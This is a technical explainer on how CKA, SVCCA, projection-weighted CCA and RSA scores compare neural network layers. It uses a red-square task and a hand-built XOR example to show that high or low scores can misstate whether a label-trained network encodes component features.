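# Interpreting CKA, SVCCA and RSA scores between networks trained on a label and networks trained on its component features

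## What the comparison is meant to decide

Each layer of a neural network is a set of units, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer below. Researchers who want to know what a network has learned often examine these activations as well as the output. One way is to compare them with the activations of a second network whose training makes it easier to guess what it has learned. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) are common ways to summarize this comparison as a single similarity score. All three scores are high when the two networks arrange the same inputs in a similar way.

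The comparison gets harder to interpret when the label has parts. Take a set of images, each with one coloured shape on a plain background. There are three colours (red, blue, green) and three shapes (square, circle, triangle), so nine kinds of image, and the label is "red square" or "not a red square". Colour and shape are the component features: the properties of the input that together fix the label. One network, the label-only network, learns from the images and the yes-or-no label and outputs nothing else. The other, the component-supervised network, learns from the same images to output the colour and the shape. (It may output the label as well.)

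Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) use almost this example in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* to explain what it means for a network to compute a feature. A vision model computes shape and colour if it outputs both correctly even for images outside its training set. The component-supervised network can be tested against that standard directly, from its outputs. The label-only network has no output for either property, so its behaviour can show little more than that it computes the label, which is why its activations are of interest.

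A researcher runs both networks on the same images, picks a layer in each, and records each layer's activations in an activation matrix, with one row per image and one column per unit. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a similarity score for representations as any function that takes two such matrices, computed on the same inputs, and returns a number. The layers can have different widths, so the columns need not correspond, but each row must represent the same image in both matrices.

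A high similarity score is meant to show that the label-only network has learned colour and shape. The component-supervised network outputs both features, so its activations must encode them, and people infer that similar activations in the label-only network encode them too. People also take a low score to mean that the label-only network has not learned these features.

The comparison is meant to show whether a network has learned the actual definition of "red square", in which case it should also recognize red squares in new sizes and places. A single similarity score is appealing because it is easy to compute, but CKA was introduced to compare networks with each other. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) used it to study whether networks with different random starting weights learn similar representations, whether layers of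 different architectures correspond, and how much the training dataset matters. Whether a network has learned shape depends on how its representations relate to a property of images, so its similarity to another network is relevant only if the two are similar in how they represent shape.

### What else could explain the score

The label-only network may have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In its images, shape separates the two classes, but so do the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) and the position in the frame. Testing on images drawn the same way as the training images cannot show which of the three rules a network follows. The red-square task can also allow a shortcut.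 If all the shapes have the same width, a square covers more area than a circle or a triangle, so a network can get every label right by counting red pixels, without representing shape. Its activations would still track how red an image is, as would those of the component-supervised network.

A network may also learn only one of the component features. If every red object in the training images happens to be a square, colour alone predicts the label, and a network can rely on it without learning shape. A single similarity score has no obvious way to show that the network learned one component but not the other.

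The label-trained network may instead have kept only the label. Nothing in its training requires it to distinguish a blue square from a green circle, since the label for both is "no". By a late layer it may have sorted the images into two groups and discarded all other differences. The component-supervised network separates all nine kinds of image, and therefore also separates the red squares from everything else. The two layers would then share only the division that the label already supplies.

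This explanation applies only to a particular layer, not to the whole network. An early layer may well have detected redness and right-angled corners, and a later one may have combined them into the label without keeping the separate features. A researcher who looks only at the later layer would find just the label, even though earlier layers represented colour and shape.

The remaining rival explanation for low scores is that the label-only network may have learned the components in another form. For example, a layer could have a separate unit for each of the nine kinds of image. Colour can be recovered from this layer (by adding up the three "red" units, for instance), and so can shape, but a red square is exactly as far from a red circle as from a blue circle. In a layer that stores colour and shape separately, the red square is closer to the red circle because they share a colour. The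 two layers contain the same information about colour and shape but differ in which images are close together, so a score that compares these arrangements will be lower.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *Representation biases* using exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network can compute it as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two routes produce different intermediate values, and each discards information that the other keeps, so no transformation fully converts one set of values into the other. Two networks can therefore compute the same answer from the same inputs but have different internal representations.

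### Four things that "learned the components" can mean

The phrase "learned colour and shape" can refer to at least four different claims, and much of the disagreement over these comparisons comes from people switching between them.

The most modest claim is that colour and shape are linearly decodable from the layer. Researchers can check this with a probe, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes as a classifier trained to predict some property from a network's internal activations. The network itself is not trained further. A linear probe can only weight the activations and add them up. If it recovers the shape in images that it did not train on, shape is linearly decodable. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, use "represents" in this sense, and their networks, which classify images by shape, colour or texture, are closely similar to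 the two here. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines decodability relative to a family of readouts and a tolerance for error, so shape can be decodable from a layer with a nonlinear probe but not with a linear one.

A stronger-sounding claim is that colour and shape account for a large share of the variance in a layer's activations from image to image. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann measure this by reversing what a probe does. They predict the activations from the feature's value alone and calculate the fraction of the variance that the prediction captures. This fraction is the feature's variance share, and it can be tiny even for a feature that a probe reads without error. For example, shape might shift the activations by a small amount, always in the same direction, while colour causes large, varied changes. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Beyond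 Decodability*. A high decoding score shows that information is available, but not how much it shapes the representation. The distinction matters a lot for similarity scores because features that are easy to compute tend to take up more of a network's variance.

Someone who credits a network with "the concept of a square" probably has a third claim in mind, that the network encodes colour and shape separately. Swapping a square for a circle should then change the activations in the same way whatever the colour. But a label-only network could get nearly everything it needs from a unit that responds only to red right-angled corners and does not respond to blue squares. In such a network, a probe could read off the shape of red objects but would fail on blue ones. A stricter version of the claim requires different units for colour and for shape, and the scores are a poor guide to whether a network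 has them. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) concludes that RSA and CKA are informative about how well one can read out a population of units on a given set of inputs, but do not determine how the population is organised internally.

The last claim is that the network uses colour and shape to produce the label. The network that counts red pixels might carry perfectly decodable shape information without using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions "leftover" information of this kind, which survives from earlier processing but which no later step uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the gap between represented and used information one of its principles, and recommends removing or changing the information inside the network and observing the effect downstream.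 The paper adds a caution that also applies here. If erasing "shape" from a layer changes the label, something the researcher erased matters, but it could be the squareness or the red area that goes with it.

If a linear probe cannot extract a property from an ordinary network, that is decent evidence that the network doesn't use the property, but not proof. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) treats decodability as necessary for use but not sufficient. This seems right if there is no limit on the probe, but a linear probe can miss a property that the model uses. The 2025 paper by Lampinen and colleagues gives an extreme example in homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. The computation uses every intermediate result, even though all of them are encrypted. The same paper notes that these schemes are too slow for many practical purposes,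 which may hint at why learning systems settle on plainer formats.

### Why the score settles none of the four directly

A similarity score is calculated from only two activation matrices. The calculation does not use the colour or shape of each image, although linear decodability and variance share are both defined in terms of these features. It also leaves out the layers above, where the network would use any such information. Separate encoding concerns how the activations change when one component changes and the other stays fixed, but the calculation does not include which images differ in which component.

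The choice of the other network connects the score to colour and shape. The component-supervised network stands in for the components, and the argument works to the extent that its activations consist of colour and shape and that only colour and shape could produce a match. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann call premises like these "linking assumptions" between representation and computation. A researcher has to defend them separately, since the score cannot establish them.

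*Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes a serious case for inferring shared features from resemblance. It argues that if a task is hard enough, few good solutions exist, so a fairly weak similarity between two networks implies a much stronger correspondence between them. If that holds, the inference is sound for some tasks. But "red square or not" is a very easy task, and the red-pixel counter shows how much room it leaves for different solutions. The paper also grants that raw RSA and CKA scores depend on factors unrelated to the task, such as how many copies of a feature a layer contains, and it proposes correcting the scores before relying on them.

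### Two ways to be wrong

A reader can wrongly conclude from a high similarity score that a network represents colour and shape, when the score is high because of the label or a shortcut such as pixel count. The mistake tends to surface late, when someone shows the network a small red square or a large red circle and the pixel count gives the wrong answer.

The reader can also reject components that are present. This happens when the score is low because the two networks store colour and shape in different arrangements, or because the researcher compared a layer that comes after the network has already combined them. The researcher may then discard a sound network or spend extra labelling effort training it on features it already represents. This error probably gets less attention because a low score looks like the cautious result. Klabunde and colleagues warn against reading a low score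 that way, because two networks that behave alike may have dissimilar representations.

Whether a reader draws the wrong conclusion from a score depends on which of the four claims they are judging. Suppose that shape is linearly decodable from the label-only network but accounts for very little of the variance, and that the network ignores it when producing the label. If the score is high, a reader who concludes that shape is decodable is right by luck, but one who concludes that the network uses shape is wrong. If the score is low, a reader can correctly conclude that shape plays no part in the label, but would be wrong to conclude that the layer contains no information about shape.

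## How CKA, SVCCA and RSA are computed and what they ignore

CKA, SVCCA and RSA all compare the same two activation matrices, X from the label-only network and Y from the component-supervised network. Both matrices have n rows, one per input.

### Linear CKA

1. Centre the columns of both matrices. For each unit, subtract its mean activation over the n inputs, so that a constant offset has no effect.
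2. Compute YᵀX, where Yᵀ is Y with its rows and columns exchanged. The result is a table with one entry for every pair of units, one from each network. Each entry is n − 1 times the covariance of the two units, so it is far from zero when they rise and fall together.
3. Square every entry and add up the squares. This sum is the squared Frobenius norm, written ‖YᵀX‖²_F.
4. Divide by the Frobenius norms of XᵀX and YᵀY (this time the square roots of the sums), so that a layer with larger activations does not get a higher score.

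$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

Linear CKA lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 when no unit in one layer covaries with any unit in the other. Kornblith and colleagues note that it is equivalent to the RV coefficient, which statisticians described in 1976.

The same number can be computed by comparing inputs. The matrix XXᵀ has n rows and n columns, and its entry for inputs i and j is the dot product of their activation rows. The entry is positive when the two inputs move the layer's activations away from their average in similar directions. Multiplying XXᵀ and YYᵀ entry by entry and adding up the products gives ‖YᵀX‖²_F. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two matrices when each is written as one long list of numbers, as *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes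 it.

Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with another measure of how similar two inputs are, usually a radial basis function (RBF), which decreases with distance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that an RBF with a narrow bandwidth emphasises close neighbours over the global arrangement. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from the linear and RBF versions in most of their experiments. From here on, "CKA" means the linear version. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) show in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that the plain formula's score approaches 1 for random data when units far outnumber inputs. A debiased version corrects this.

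### CKA as a sum over principal components

The formula above hides how unequally CKA treats different parts of a representation. Principal component analysis makes this visible. It finds the direction in a layer's activations along which the inputs vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction i in X comes with two things:

- a pattern **u**ᵢ, which is a list of n numbers giving the position of each input along that direction, scaled so that the squares add up to 1;
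- a size λᵢ, which is n − 1 times the variance along that direction.

Let **v**ⱼ and μⱼ be the patterns and sizes for Y. Kornblith and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

The squared dot product is 1 when two patterns are identical or differ only in sign, and 0 when they are uncorrelated. CKA sums the squared dot products over every pair of directions, weighting each by the product of the two directions' variances.

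Suppose each layer has just two directions. One separates red from not red and has variance 1, and the other separates square from not square and has variance 0.1. (These two patterns are uncorrelated when there are equal numbers of all nine kinds of image.) Redness contributes 1 × 1 = 1 to the numerator, and squareness contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. So a direction with a tenth of the variance in both layers contributes a hundredth as much.

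If the label-only layer has an unrelated feature in place of squareness, such as the object's position in the frame, with the same variance of 0.1, the numerator falls from 1.01 to 1, the denominator stays at 1.01, and CKA is 0.990. If it has nothing in place of squareness, CKA is 0.995. Losing squareness completely therefore lowers CKA by at most 0.01, even though squareness makes up 9% of the variance of the component-supervised layer.

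The squaring happens only when both layers give squareness little variance. A component-supervised network has to output the shape, so it may well give squareness as much variance as redness. The weight on squareness is then 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, instead of 0.01. CKA is 0.77 if the label-only layer has squareness at variance 0.1, and 0.71 if it has only redness. A researcher can't tell from 0.77 alone that shape is present and perfectly readable in the label-only layer. Kornblith and colleagues found that what two image classifiers share lies mainly in their largest principal components, so the lopsided case is realistic.

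### SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) removes the variance weights. It looks for a weighted sum of the units in one layer and a weighted sum of the units in the other that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then looks for another such pair, uncorrelated with the pair already found, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, put a truncation in front of it:

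1. Centre both matrices and find the principal components of each.
2. In each matrix, keep the largest components until together they account for 99% of the variance. Drop the rest.
3. Run CCA on what remains. The outputs are the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, …, ρ_c, each between 0 and 1, where c is the number of directions in the smaller of the two truncated matrices.
4. Average them.

$$\mathrm{SVCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\rho_i$$

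Published versions of SVCCA differ in small ways that change the score. Raghu and colleagues write the divisor as the size of the smaller layer, while Kornblith and colleagues divide by the smaller number of retained directions. Some researchers average the squared correlations rather than the correlations themselves. Anyone comparing SVCCA values from two papers should check which divisor each used and whether it squared the correlations.

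With squared correlations and no truncation, CCA can be written with the same patterns as CKA, where p is the number of directions in the smaller layer:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_i\rho_i^2=\frac{1}{p}\sum_i\sum_j(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j)^2$$

CCA does not depend on the variances λᵢ and μⱼ. If position replaces squareness in the two-direction example, the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so their average is 0.5, where CKA was 0.990. CCA can also be higher than CKA. If redness has variance 1 and squareness 0.1 in one layer, and the reverse holds in the other, CCA is 1 and CKA is 0.2.

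The truncation in SVCCA reintroduces variance as a cut-off. If squareness accounts for 9% of the variance, the 99% rule keeps it and it counts as much as redness, but if it accounts for only 0.5%, step 2 removes it and it contributes nothing to the final average.

Raghu and colleagues justify the cut by arguing that low-variance directions in neural networks are mostly noise. They also found that a network trained on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs in ten classes) kept nearly all its accuracy when they restricted a 512-unit layer to the 25 leading directions found by SVCCA. But they measured accuracy on the label, and a direction the network doesn't need for predicting the label may still carry one of the component features. This makes the 99% rule riskier for studying component features than for the questions Raghu and colleagues were asking.

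Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, object to the plain average because it treats every canonical direction as equally important. They compared a layer during training with the same layer at the end, and found that many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had settled. The directions that had settled early stayed stable, while the others kept drifting, which suggests that the network did not need them. Their alternative, projection-weighted CCA, replaces the average with a weighted one:

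$$\mathrm{PWCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_k\lvert\mathbf{h}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_k\rvert$$

Here **h**ᵢ is the pattern over inputs of the i-th canonical direction in X, scaled to length 1, and **x**ₖ is column k of X, the activations of a single unit. The weight αᵢ is large when the direction accounts for much of the units' activity. In the example that replaces squareness with position, the weighted score for a layer of two units is 0.76, between 0.5 for plain CCA and 0.990 for CKA. Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on synthetic data with some shared directions. As they added unshared ones, the plain average fell steeply, SVCCA fell less, and the weighted score barely changed.

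Projection-weighted CCA computes its weights from X alone, so swapping the two networks can change the result. A report of the score should state which network supplied the weights.

### RSA

RSA comes from neuroscience. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced it for comparing brain recordings with computational models, where it is hard to say which unit of the model corresponds to which recording channel. It avoids the problem by comparing distances between inputs:

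1. Choose a distance between two rows of activations. Common choices are the Euclidean distance, its square, and the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation of the two rows across units.
2. Compute the distance between every pair of inputs in X and put the results in a table Dˣ with n rows and n columns. Do the same for Y to get Dʸ.
3. Take the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal of each table. The diagonal is all zeros and the lower half repeats the upper half. Nine images give 36 distances.
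4. Correlate the two lists of distances.

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{upper}(D^X),\ \mathrm{upper}(D^Y)\big)$$

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the distance table as a summary of which distinctions a representation emphasises. For a layer that mostly encodes redness, the table has large distances between red and non-red images and small distances between other pairs.

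RSA is a family of scores. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity scores, leaves two functions open in its definition, one for comparing inputs and one for comparing the resulting tables. According to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), the original proposal compared the tables with the Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of their entries. Others use the ordinary (Pearson) correlation or the cosine. An RSA score of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which two functions were used.

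Williams (2025) proves in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* that linear CKA equals RSA with squared Euclidean distances, if one centres the full distance tables and compares them by their cosine. The squared distance between inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ is their dot product. Centring a table subtracts whatever is constant along a row or a column, which removes Kᵢᵢ and Kⱼⱼ. This leaves −2 times the centred dot products, and the −2 cancels in the cosine because it appears in both tables.

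Without centring, the cosine version of RSA can be too high. Williams gives an example with three inputs in two dimensions where CKA is 0 but uncentred RSA is about 1/3, the lowest value possible for three points in the plane. Williams omits the Spearman version because it is hard to analyse, and the variance weights in the CKA formula do not apply to it exactly. But if the distances are Euclidean, high-variance components still largely determine which inputs are far apart, because a squared Euclidean distance is the sum of squared differences along each principal component.

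### What leaves each score unchanged

Each score has its own invariances, which are changes to the activations that don't affect the score. Four kinds of change matter most here. A rotation (reflections included) moves all the inputs' activation vectors together without changing the distances between them. Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number. An invertible linear map can also stretch, squeeze or shear the activations differently in different directions, as long as the change can be undone. A permutation reorders the units.

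| Score | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Unit permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if the truncation keeps the same subspace | Yes |
| Projection-weighted CCA | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| RSA, Euclidean distance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| RSA, correlation distance | No | Yes | No | Yes |

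A similarity measure should at least be invariant to permutation, since the order of units in a layer is arbitrary. Invariance to rotation ignores more, because a rotation can spread a feature from one unit across all of them without changing the score. Projection-weighted CCA is not invariant to rotation, because its weights sum absolute values over units, and a rotation changes each unit's activations.

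Correlation distance is not invariant to rotation because it subtracts the mean over units from each row, and rotating the layer changes this mean. Murphy and colleagues describe both correlation-based and cosine-based RSA as sensitive to rotation, but that seems too broad. The cosine between two rows depends only on their lengths and their dot product, and a rotation preserves both.

### Why Kornblith and colleagues rejected CCA

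A decent argument for a score that ignores every invertible linear map is that the next layer of a network usually begins by applying a linear map. Replacing X with XA and the next layer's weights W with A⁻¹W leaves the network's output unchanged. On this view, which Kornblith and colleagues credit to Raghu and colleagues, X and XA are the same representation in different coordinates.

Kornblith and colleagues prove that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, any score invariant to invertible linear maps gives the same result whatever the activations are, provided that the rows are linearly independent. With n inputs and at least n units, some invertible linear map carries the n rows of X onto any other n independent rows, so the score must be the same for X and its replacement. For CCA, this score is 1, a perfect match. For example, if CCA compares two layers of 512 units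 on nine images, one of each kind, it will almost certainly return 1, even if one of the networks is untrained. SVCCA partly avoids this problem because it reduces the number of directions before applying CCA.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" argues that training does not treat activations X and an invertible linear transformation of them, XA, alike. Gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions, and networks with different random starting weights end up with similar large principal components. The scale of a direction is therefore a repeatable property of a network, and CCA discards it.

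Whether CCA or CKA is more suitable depends on the claim. CCA's invariance to scale better suits claims about whether shape is linearly decodable, since that does not depend on shape's scale, at least with unlimited data and no noise. CKA better suits claims about shape's share of the variance, because that share depends on scale and CKA preserves scale information.

CKA became popular because of a layer-matching test. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks on CIFAR-10 with the same ten-layer architecture but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted how often it was in the same position. They left out the output layer, so a random guess among the remaining nine would be right about 11% of the time. They repeated the test on Transformer encoders (the architecture behind most language models) trained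 to translate English into German. The table gives the percentage of correct matches, with the Transformer layers compared using activations taken just after layer normalisation, a rescaling step.

| Score | Image networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 78.2 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 85.4 |
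| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 88.5 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 |

On the image networks, linear CKA is almost perfect and the CCA family is close to chance. Changing the truncation threshold did not make SVCCA work well. On the Transformers the gap disappears, and linear CKA is among the lower scores at this point in the layer. The Transformer comparison used 75,804 tokens as inputs, which probably gave CCA the surplus of rows it needs. CKA's 99.3% therefore applies to one kind of network and does not establish that CKA is the better score in general.

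The layer-matching test also pairs networks that learned the same task in the same architecture. It shows that CKA can find the corresponding layer when there clearly is one. A label-only network and a component-supervised network have different outputs, and a similarity measure could pass this test without showing whether a particular feature is present in both.

### What a score of exactly 1 guarantees

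CKA is a cosine, so it equals 1 only when the two lists of input similarities point in the same direction. *Contravariance Theory* puts this as two geometries lying "on the same positive ray". In symbols, XXᵀ = s²YYᵀ for some positive number s. Two centred sets of points with the same dot products have the same shape, which gives

$$X = s\,Y R$$

where R is a rotation or reflection (if the layers have different widths, add columns of zeros to the narrower one). This is a strong result. If a linear probe reads shape from the component-supervised layer, then rotating and rescaling its weights gives a probe that reads shape from the label-only layer equally well. Shape also has the same variance share in both. The guarantee covers only the n inputs in the comparison, and it leaves open whether any later layer uses the information.

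A score of 0.99 does not give an approximate version of this guarantee for each feature. In the two-direction example, CKA was 0.990 with squareness missing altogether. It is possible to work out from the formula how large a missing direction can be. If a principal component of Y with size μ leaves no linear trace in X, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)\ \le\ \sqrt{1-\frac{\mu^2}{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

A score of 0.99 rules out the complete absence of a component only if its μ exceeds about 14% of the square root of Σμⱼ². Researchers can compute this threshold from the component-supervised network alone, and it is worth doing before interpreting a high score. If the μ for shape falls below the threshold, a score of 0.99 is compatible with a label-only layer that contains no shape information.

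CKA can stay high even when X lacks many small directions that together hold much of the variance in Y. If Y has one direction with variance 1 and a hundred with variance 0.01 each, and X has only the large one, then X lacks half of the variance in Y, yet CKA is 0.995. The hundred small variances add up to 1, but CKA depends on their squares, which add up to only 0.01.

Procrustes distance is more sensitive to the difference between these two layers. It measures the distance that remains after rotating one set of points to match the other as closely as possible. For these layers, after scaling both to the same total variance, it is 0.77 on a scale from 0 to about 1.41. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, prove more generally that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between what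 linear readouts extract from two layers, but that the converse can fail when the layers differ along many directions at once.

### CKA as an average over readouts

Harvey and colleagues also give the most useful account of what CKA has to do with decoding. Let **z** be a target, meaning a list of n numbers, one for each input. It could be +1 for every square and −1 for everything else. A linear readout multiplies the units by weights **w** to produce the predictions X**w**. Choose the weights that maximise the overlap between prediction and target, minus a cost for large weights:

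$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbf{z}^{\top}X\mathbf{w}-\frac{b}{2}\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$$

where b sets how much large weights cost. The best weights are Xᵀ**z**/(nb), so the predictions are proportional to XXᵀ**z**. The same steps for the other layer give predictions proportional to YYᵀ**z**. The agreement between the two readouts is the dot product of their predictions, which is proportional to **z**ᵀXXᵀYYᵀ**z**.

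Averaging this agreement over many random targets, whose values have equal variance and are uncorrelated across inputs, gives a quantity proportional to the numerator of CKA. Normalizing it by the matching averages for each layer with itself gives CKA exactly. If the penalty applies to the variance of the readout's output instead of its weights, the same procedure gives the mean squared canonical correlation. This difference explains why CKA gives more weight to high-variance directions. Reading a low-variance direction takes large weights, so the penalty on weights reduces that direction's contribution to CKA, while CCA penalizes low- and high-variance directions equally.

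A typical target in this average is an arbitrary assignment of numbers to images rather than a meaningful feature, because the values for different images are uncorrelated. The numerator of CKA is also the sum of the agreements over any n orthogonal targets of length 1. With 1,000 images, one of these targets can be squareness (centred and rescaled), and the others can be any 999 that complete the set. Squareness then supplies one of the 1,000 terms, and the size of that term depends on how much variance squareness has in each layer. In the example where both layers encoded squareness at variance 0.1, its term was 0.01 out of a total of 1.01, and the total can stay high even if this term is zero.

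Harvey and colleagues mention three alternatives to the average: the target on which the readouts agree most, the one on which they agree least, and one fixed in advance. The fixed target suits a question about a named component. Setting the target **z** to squareness adds information about each image's shape that an ordinary similarity score leaves out.

The result measures whether two readouts agree, and they can agree by making the same mistakes. Suppose the label is "red square" and both layers have kept only the label. Every red square is a square, so the label is a weak clue to shape, and both readouts will use it. They will identify the red squares, miss the blue and green ones, and agree perfectly. To detect these errors, a researcher has to compare the predictions with the actual shapes.

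## A worked example in which the right answer is known

It is hard to tell when a score between trained networks is misleading, because nobody can look up whether the label-only network contains the components. The four layers below instead have activations written by hand, with the components deliberately included or left out, so their scores can be calculated and checked against a known answer. These activations contain no noise, and those from a real network would be messier.

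### The label and the four layers

Let a and b be two component features. Each is +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half, and they are independent of each other. The label is y = ab, which is +1 when a and b agree and −1 when they differ. This is XOR with the sign flipped. There are four equally common types of input:

| a | b | y |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
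| −1 | −1 | +1 |

XOR is a convenient label because it is uncorrelated with either component. a is +1 for half of the inputs with y = +1 and for half of the inputs with y = −1. Someone who knows only the label can therefore predict a, or b, no better than chance.

| Layer | Units | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | √10·y | a label-only network that kept nothing but the label |
| L1 | √10·y, a, b | a label-only network that kept both components |
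| C0 | a, b | a component-supervised network trained on the components alone |
| C1 | √10·y, a, b | a component-supervised network trained on the components and the label |

The factor √10 gives the label a variance of 10, while each component has a variance of 1. Ten separate units that each carry y at variance 1 would give the same CKA and RSA scores as one unit carrying √10·y. This is the most favorable case possible for the comparison because L1 and C1 are identical.

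A linear probe decodes a and b from L1 without error, because each has its own unit, but performs at chance on L0. A score that tracked the components should therefore be high for L1 and low for L0, whichever component-supervised layer the researcher uses.

### Linear CKA

The patterns y, a and b are uncorrelated, so only matching patterns contribute to the numerator of CKA, and each contributes the product of its two variances. For L0 and C1 the only match is the label:

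$$\mathrm{CKA}(L0,C1)=\frac{10\times10}{10\times\sqrt{10^2+1^2+1^2}}=\frac{100}{100.995}=0.990$$

For L1 and C0 the matches are a and b:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(L1,C0)=\frac{1\times1+1\times1}{\sqrt{10^2+1^2+1^2}\times\sqrt{1^2+1^2}}=\frac{2}{14.283}=0.140$$

L1 and C1 are the same layer and score 1. L0 and C0 have no pattern in common and score 0.

CKA can be 0.990 when the label-only layer contains no information about either component, and 0.140 when both components are perfectly decodable from it. A researcher who treated any score above 0.5 as a sign of shared components would wrongly conclude that L0 contains them after comparing it with C1, and that L1 does not after comparing it with C0. The two component-supervised layers, C0 and C1, also score only 0.140 with each other, since C1 equals L1, although both contain a and b in exactly the same form.

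If the comparison layer is fixed, the layer that keeps the components correctly scores higher in this example than the layer that contains only the label (1 against 0.990 with C1, and 0.140 against 0 with C0). But the order with C1 can reverse if the label's variance changes. Suppose the label-only network kept both components and gave the label a variance of 1 instead of 10, so that the components make up two thirds of the layer's variance. Its CKA with C1 would be 12/(√3 × √102) = 0.686, well below the 0.990 of the layer that contains only the label, even though the new layer contains the components the researcher is looking for.

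The size of the error depends on the label's variance. If the label has variance v in both L1 and C1, the two misleading scores are

$$\mathrm{CKA}(L0,C1)=\frac{v}{\sqrt{v^2+2}},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}(L1,C0)=\frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt{v^2+2}}$$

The variance of L0 itself drops out, because CKA ignores uniform scaling.

| Label variance v | Variance share of a and b together in C1 | L0–C1 | L1–C0 |
|---|---|---|---|
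| 1 | 67% | 0.577 | 0.816 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.905 | 0.426 |
| 5 | 29% | 0.962 | 0.272 |
| 10 | 17% | 0.990 | 0.140 |

The squares of the two scores always add up to 1, so a larger label variance makes both errors worse. Even with v = 3, where the components account for 40% of the variance in C1, a layer without them scores 0.905.

This example doesn't show that real layers have label variances like these. But Kornblith and colleagues report that in the last hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, the part that two networks shared had roughly ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. That would fit a layer dominated by the label, though it doesn't prove it.

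*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that the L0–C1 error can arise outside hand-made examples. The researchers adjusted random noise by gradient descent until its similarity to a set of brain recordings was close to the maximum, and trained decoders along the way to read the variables of the animals' task from the adjusted data. One set of recordings came from monkeys that had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. The adjusted data reached a CKA near 1 with these recordings, but a decoder still could not recover which of the two the monkey was attending to as well as it could from the recordings. On another dataset with a similar task, the variable did become readable, at scores that ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 depending on the similarity measure. Ordinary networks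 are not optimised to raise the score, so the result shows that CKA can be high when a task variable is less decodable than in the recordings, but not how often this happens.

The L1–C0 error has a counterpart in *Contravariance Theory*, which gives a proof that CKA can approach zero for two layers with the same features and the same output. One layer has M copies of a first feature and a single copy of a second, and the other layer has the numbers reversed. Splitting the outgoing weights among the copies keeps the output unchanged. The CKA of the two layers is

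$$\frac{2M}{M^2+1}$$

which is 0.198 for ten copies and 0.020 for a hundred. This is a harsher case than L1 and C0, since there one layer at least lacks a linear copy of the label. Here each layer is an invertible linear map of the other, and the paper concludes that a low raw CKA "by itself proves little".

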